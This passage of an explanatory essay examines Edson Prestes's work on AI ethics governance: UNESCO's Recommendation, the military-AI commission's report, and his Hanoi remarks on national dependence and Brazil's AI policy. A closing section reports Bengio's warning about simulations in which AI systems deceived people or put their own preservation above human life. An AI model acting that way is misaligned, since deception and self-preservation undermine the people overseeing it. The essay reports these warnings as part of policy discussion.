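- international development and the environment
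- gender, culture, education and research
- communication, the economy and labour, and health

Some of the Recommendation's provisions are definite. Governments should not allow AI to be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and they should not give AI systems legal personality. The last point is in line with IEEE 7007-2021. Like the Panel, the Recommendation also addresses life and death decisions. It says that humans should not cede them to AI systems "as a rule", which allows cases like the car that brakes by itself, but also exceptions that the Panel would have disliked.

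UNESCO has built two tools to help put the text into practice. In one, the readiness assessment, a government and its advisers answer questions about their country's laws, institutions, research, economy and infrastructure, then use the answers to work out what is missing. For example, a country might find that it has a data protection law but no regulator with the staff to enforce it.

The ethical impact assessment examines a particular system and is mainly for public bodies about to buy or use one. Before the hospital in the earlier example received its care robot, it would ask what the robot is for, who might be harmed, and how well the design meets each of the Recommendation's principles. Someone answering the privacy questions would have a fair chance of noticing that the robot could tell visitors about a patient's epilepsy. The assessment works only if that person knows enough to ask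 and has the authority to delay the purchase.

Dozens of countries, Chile among the first, have used the readiness assessment. Prestes joined AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network UNESCO created in 2024 to match governments with specialists who can advise them on implementation. UNESCO is also one of the four offices that now run the Global Dialogue's secretariat. This is a fair amount of activity for a non-binding text, but its effect on AI systems is hard to establish. The readiness assessment describes a country's laws and institutions, and if the government later passes an AI law, the assessment may have been one cause among several. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has also given legislators elsewhere a model.

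### The Global Commission on military AI

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023, at the first of a series of summits on the subject. Its task was to connect the scattered groups working on military AI and give states and industry practical guidance. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies ran its secretariat. From July 2024 it met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe, but not in Latin America.

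Prestes joined in 2024 at the Dutch ministry's invitation. His page calls him a "Member" of the commission in one place and a member of its Expert Advisory Group in another. The commission's report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), lists him among the 31 members of the advisory group, not among the 17 commissioners besides the chair. It would be wrong to quote the report as his opinion, because responsibility for its conclusions "rests solely with the Chair and Commissioners" and they need not reflect the experts' views. The report also thanks three advisers for sustained work on the drafts, but Prestes is not one of them.

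The commissioners' central idea is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start. For example, a lawyer who reviews target-suggestion software the week before deployment can approve or reject it, but by then it is expensive to add a log of what the officer using it saw or a display of the software's uncertainty. If the army asks for both in the first contract, investigators can later find out whether the officer had a real chance to disagree.

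Three principles support this idea. Military AI must comply with international law, developers must design and test it systematically so that humans remain responsible for critical decisions, and the people who use it must have the training and support to exercise judgment. The commissioners then make five core recommendations:

- to ground military AI in ethical principles and international law
- to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control
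- to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, backed by training and testing
- to establish a permanent international dialogue
- to create a central network of experts to help states build capacity

The nuclear recommendation is weaker than its headline suggests. States should agree to it "at a legally binding level", but the explanation below the headline allows them to pursue it through national policy declarations, which a later government could usually withdraw.

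In an April 2025 policy note, *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, Prestes and fellow advisers Sánchez-Pi and Martinez argue that governments need precise shared definitions before they can write effective rules. If a treaty banned AI systems that cross some red line, but defined AI as software that learns from its users' data, it would not cover an expert system, whose rules a human specialist wrote in advance, however dangerous that system was. A ban on behaviour that designers explicitly program would not cover a swarm of drones that does something nobody programmed, which can happen even when each drone follows simple rules.

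The three of them recommend ontologies as the remedy and cite both IEEE standards that Prestes helped lead. They also sketch a small ontology of military tasks, in which every task has a goal, legal requirements, a level of command and at least one agent to perform it. They acknowledge that the existing standards cover only a few general terms and that the military field needs its own. In March 2024, Brazil had already proposed IEEE 7007-2021 to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons as a basis for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that make states less suspicious of one another.

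The examples of badly drawn bans are convincing, but imprecise vocabulary may not be the main obstacle to agreement. Prestes and colleagues concede that drafters sometimes leave a term vague on purpose, to allow for future technology. Diplomats also have reason to use vague terms, which can let two governments sign a text that neither would sign if it were exact. And a state that wants to keep autonomous weapons will vote against a ban even if its wording is precise. The UN's talks on these weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

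*Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, cites the policy note to support the general point that good recommendations depend on understanding how complex military operations are. The note was one of a series by the advisers, and the commission did not adopt any of these papers as its own position.

States took up part of the commission's advice at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, takes note of the report and invites governments and companies to develop a "responsible by design" approach. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, finds all three of the commission's principles in the document but only two of its five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policy. The other three, the human-control rule for nuclear weapons, the permanent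 dialogue and the expert network, are missing. That count may be slightly harsh on the expert network, because the document does encourage "knowledge-sharing hubs", but it contains nothing like the central network the commissioners had in mind.

The summit document assigns legal and ethical responsibility to states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms". IEEE 7007-2021, the standard Prestes chaired, is less strict on this point because it would let a robot share ethical responsibility when it works in a team that humans direct. An army that used the standard's terms as written could therefore contradict the summit text.

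Of the 85 states at the summit, 40 had endorsed the document by late February, fewer than had backed either of the two earlier summit texts. The list of endorsing states in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes Chile, Ecuador and Panama, but not Brazil, the United States or China.

Some of the discussion has since moved to the UN. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that member states and NGOs met in Geneva for three days in June 2026 to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that these talks could grow into a single permanent forum, which would be close to the dialogue the commission recommended. It also predicts that the great powers' reluctance to make joint rules will hinder this.

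## What Prestes says about rights, dignity and the Global South

Prestes negotiated most of the texts in his career with other people. He has made fewer statements in his own name, and they are mostly short. They are notes on his university page, remarks that journalists and rapporteurs wrote down at events, and a few interviews.

### Human rights and unequal power

His clearest written statement on rights is on his UFRGS page, in an entry about UNESCO's adoption of its Recommendation in November 2021. He praises the text for putting human rights "at the forefront" of its recommendations to governments, and expects this to bring out the benefits of AI as well as limit its risks. On this view, rights can be a reason to provide technology as well as to restrict it. The right to health, for example, is a reason to stop a hospital from using an unreliable diagnostic program and to get a reliable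 one to a clinic in the Amazon that has no radiologist.

Human rights are a practical starting point for global rules because most governments have already signed treaties that protect them. They give less guidance when two rights conflict. A filter that removes threats from a social network protects some users' safety, but its mistakes restrict other users' freedom of expression. An instruction to "respect human rights" isn't enough for an engineer to decide how strict to make the filter. Prestes has wanted something more specific, and on the High-level Panel he proposed a new Universal Declaration for the digital world. He also discusses human rights for a digital world in an undated EqualAI podcast interview, *Dr. Edson Prestes*.

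In the same entry on his page, Prestes writes that "we have the real chance to break the power asymmetry in the domain". He doesn't specify whose power he means. If he means the asymmetry between governments, UNESCO was a reasonable place to address it, since every member state has one vote there. But the United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, was not a member in 2021. A small country can cite the Recommendation when refusing to buy a mass surveillance system, but the Recommendation doesn't transfer chips, data or money between countries, so it gives that country little help in building a useful system of its own.

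### Empathy and companion robots

By 2025 Prestes was also talking about unequal power within countries. At a Brazilian seminar on AI and the environment that year, he said (in translation) that the big problem "comes long before the technology" and is a lack of empathy, compassion and altruism. The organiser's rapporteurs quoted and summarised his remarks in a report, LAPIN (2026).

According to the summary, he argued that a technical and economic elite should not control the debate on AI, and that barriers between disciplines shut out activists and the communities that AI affects. He wanted innovation to be judged by one question, "does this improve people's quality of life?"

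Another speaker at the seminar, Roberto Anacé, described a case to which that question applies. He is chief of the Anacé, an Indigenous people in Caucaia, in north-eastern Brazil, who oppose a data centre that TikTok and the energy company Casa dos Ventos plan to build there. He said that nobody had consulted them and that they had learned of the project from the press. He also spoke about dignity, saying that he did not want to be a label or a number.

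A data centre might improve life slightly for millions of people who watch videos but make it much worse for a few thousand who live nearby. Prestes's question doesn't settle how to weigh the two groups. His call to bring affected communities into the debate helps more, because the Anacé could at least have explained what they might lose before anyone chose the site.

Others on Prestes's panel put less weight on character. Rodolfo Avelino, of Brazil's internet steering committee, blamed the small group of companies that control the largest data centres. Julia Catão Dias, of the consumer institute IDEC, wanted the debate to centre on nature instead of human beings, which would lead to firm limits on AI. Their explanations seem more useful in a case like Caucaia, because a compassionate engineer at one of these companies could design a more efficient cooling system but probably couldn't relocate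 the data centre.

The title of the EqualAI interview raises a different question, whether people can "ingrain" empathy in AI. A companion robot might detect that an old woman is sad and answer in a gentle voice, but that wouldn't provide the human empathy that Prestes said at the seminar was missing. Her family might even visit less because the robot is there.

*RobotEthics*, an unsigned page from Prestes's laboratory, treats the loss of human contact as a research question but cites no studies. Prestes himself was a guest editor of a 2020 journal issue on the technology and ethics of robots for elderly care. The effect on human contact depends largely on what the robot replaces. If it fetches and carries things, giving a nurse more time to talk, the person receiving care could have more human company.

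### "Within hours"

On 2 December 2025 Prestes spoke in Hanoi at a symposium on AI ethics and safety, one of the events around the VinFuture Prize, a Vietnamese science award. The news site VietNamNet reported two arguments from him. It paraphrased the first, a warning that an AI system from one country can reach the whole world within hours. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer in one country releases an AI system on a digital platform.
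2. Within hours, people in almost every other country can use it.
3. If the system has a dangerous flaw, it can therefore harm people whose governments had no say in its design.
4. A government's own rules reach only part of this chain, so governments need to cooperate.

Only the second step is clearly Prestes's. VietNamNet attributes the call for cooperation to the event's experts in general, though it also reports that he wanted all countries to take part in developing ethical AI.

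The second step is true of a chatbot or an app but less true of the robots Prestes has spent most of his career on, because a company still has to ship a robot, clear customs and find someone to repair it. A safety inspector has time to examine a care robot before it enters a hospital, but not a program that nurses download overnight.

The fourth step needs a qualification, because a government can do a lot alone if the developer has business to lose in its country. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It let Meta resume about two months later, after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. Brazil did this without a treaty, but it needed a large market and a regulator willing to act. A country with two million people and no such regulator would have had much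 less influence over Meta.

National rules are weakest against open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and retrain it. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and a regulator may have no company to fine. Countries would have to cooperate earlier, for instance by agreeing on which tests a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights.

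### "Will always depend on others"

VietNamNet quotes Prestes's second argument: "A nation that only uses technology will always depend on others." He added that a country that builds its own technology "can protect its own values." His reasoning seems to be that whoever builds a system decides how it behaves, and that these decisions express values, so a country that only buys systems also gets other people's values.

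A hospital in Porto Alegre that ran its patient helpline on a foreign company's chatbot would be dependent in the sense Prestes means. The company could raise the price, withdraw the model or change the chatbot's answers about abortion, and the hospital might find out only when patients complained.

The hospital could instead download an open-weight model and retrain it on Brazilian Portuguese and the public health service's guidelines. Nobody abroad could switch it off or change its answers. The hospital would not know everything that went into the original training, and it would have to wait for someone else to publish a better model. But it would be far less dependent, even though Brazil had not built the model. This hospital falls somewhere between using and developing, the only two categories in Prestes's sentence.

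His two arguments also conflict over open-weight models, which are a poorer country's cheapest way out of dependence but also the systems that cross borders most freely. At the same symposium, Bùi Thế Duy, Vietnam's deputy minister of science and technology, saw no such conflict. He said that openness both strengthens domestic capability and serves as a foundation for safety, according to Việt Nam News' *International forum discusses AI ethics and safety for humanity* (2025). Outsiders can inspect an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they can also strip out its safeguards, a problem Duy did not address in his remarks.

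Most countries can't build a leading model from scratch. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, if costs kept rising at the same rate, the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars each by 2027. A government could spend that much and still need foreign chips. VietNamNet advises Vietnam to build models for its own needs, such as disaster management and farming, rather than compete with the largest companies. This advice appears to be the site's own, but it makes Prestes's argument more practical, because a flood-warning model for the Mekong delta doesn't need all the abilities of a leading model.

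The second half of the argument, that developing technology lets a nation protect its values, is harder to defend. Prestes said that it "can", but a government that builds its own systems can also use them against its citizens. A domestic facial recognition system might free a country from foreign suppliers and still help the police follow journalists. Domestic ownership changes who makes the decisions, but it doesn't ensure that the decisions are good or that the people affected have any part in them.

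A country can also protect its values without developing the technology, as Brazil's order to Meta showed. According to VietNamNet's account of Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher at the same event, Vietnam could lead in ethical frameworks without leading in core AI technology, much as Estonia became a model of digital government despite its size. Prestes's own career is a small example, since he led work on an ethics standard from a country with no leading AI company.

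### Shared rules and local values

In his Hanoi remarks, Prestes argues both for common rules and for each nation protecting its own values. These positions are compatible if the common rules set a minimum and leave the rest to each country. For example, every country might forbid social scoring, while one lets doctors discuss a diagnosis with the patient's family and another requires written consent. Prestes's emphasis on human rights suggests this reading, though he doesn't state it in Hanoi.

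VietNamNet calls for shared standards and compares them to those in aviation. The comparison works for some risks. Governments agree on what a plane crash is and none of them wants one, and the same is probably true of an AI system that helps someone break into a power grid. But they don't agree on what counts as harmful speech, so a global chatbot standard that covered it would either impose one country's definition on the rest or be so vague that everyone already complied.

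A rights-based minimum also has to override some local values, or at least what a government presents as local values. If a ministry declares that national harmony requires a chatbot to report dissidents, a defender of human rights has to reject the claim, even if local engineers wrote all the code. The phrase "its own values" is awkward because people within a nation disagree. At the Brazilian seminar, Andrea Camurça of the environmental group Instituto Terramar asked for the sovereignty of peoples to come before technological sovereignty. The Anacé would have little reason to welcome the data centre in Caucaia even if a Brazilian company had planned it.

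### Brazil's plan and its AI bill

Prestes was worried about Brazil's position well before Hanoi. In September 2018 UN Brazil published an interview with him under a headline giving his view that Brazil was going to be run over ("vai ser atropelado") by the digital revolution and automation. Mantelli (2018) reposted the headline on the laboratory's site in *In an interview to ONUBR, Prof. Edson Prestes gives his opinion*.

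The federal government has since adopted an AI plan with a budget of about R$23 billion up to 2028, a little over four billion US dollars. The two largest items are R$13.79 billion for business innovation and R$5.79 billion for infrastructure and AI development (Fundação Ulysses Guimarães, 2025). The second sum, about a billion dollars over several years, is roughly what Cottier and colleagues expected a single leading training run to cost. That is too little to compete with the largest companies but could pay for many specialised models.

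The larger item, 60 per cent of the total, is harder to judge by Prestes's standard because "business innovation" could mean developing AI or only using it productively. It could cover a cooperative in Mato Grosso that trains its own model to spot soya disease, or a retailer that subscribes to an American chatbot.

A country can spend heavily on AI infrastructure and still be, in Prestes's terms, mostly a user. Avelino told the seminar that local investment in data centres does not give a country sovereignty if companies abroad control the data and computing. He added that the jobs these centres create are temporary or highly specialised. The journalist Laís Martins accused the government of turning Brazil into a "backyard" of data centres for multinationals.

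Brazil can also protect its values through legislation. Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would sort AI systems by risk and give people rights, such as the right to an explanation, when a system makes decisions about them. The bill then went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies. According to a summary by the Chamber's legislative consultants, Carneiro, Fernandes and Diniz, in *Informação Técnica*, the committee was still holding regional seminars on the bill in October 2025, including one in Curitiba on the 22nd. Such a law would cover both foreign and Brazilian systems, so it could protect the hospital's patients whichever model answered the telephone.

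### Users in the Global South

The Global South is a loose name for the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia that have less influence over how technology is made and governed. In his sentence about dependence, Prestes presents users there mainly as people who lack something. Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, focuses on what they do with technology. In *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), she argues that Western debate about technology has become too gloomy, while many young people in the Global South are hopeful about digital tools and use them to learn, earn money and express themselves.

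Arora and Prestes can both be right about the same person. A woman in Recife who sells cakes through a messaging app may have an income she could not have had otherwise, and may lose it if the company starts charging for each message. Arora's argument is a good reason not to treat her as a victim or restrict the app on her behalf without asking her, and Prestes's is a good reason to make it possible for someone in Brazil to build an alternative.

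Ray Baniwa, an Indigenous communicator who spoke at the 2025 seminar, wanted Indigenous peoples to make technology their ally. The seminar report describes environmental agents who combine technology with traditional knowledge to monitor the climate. Baniwa also warned that companies could train AI on ancestral knowledge stored on their platforms without the consent of the peoples it came from.

### Loss of control

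Two other speakers in Hanoi raised a danger that neither of Prestes's arguments addresses. Yoshua Bengio warned that AI agents might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five to ten years, and pointed to simulations in which AI systems had deceived people or put their own preservation above human life. Geoffrey Hinton said that AI can behave as an agent as well as a tool, so human supervision has to be an absolute principle. Việt Nam News reports both warnings but does not quote Prestes, and VietNamNet gives no view of his on the subject, so neither report shows whether he agrees with Bengio and Hinton.

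Phi Robotics Research Lab's *Entrevista ao Canaltech* (2017) announced an interview with Prestes under the headline "we don't need to be afraid of machines". The headline doesn't specify which fear he meant, and people then worried at least as much about robots taking their jobs. A later podcast interview, VinFuture's *Designing AI for Humanity*, includes the ethical risks of today's AI among its themes, but its description doesn't name them.

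The High-level Panel's principle that machines should not make life and death decisions concerns decisions that people choose to hand over to a machine, whereas Bengio and Hinton were warning about machines that might act against the people in charge of them. The principle is also not a substitute for a statement by Prestes himself.
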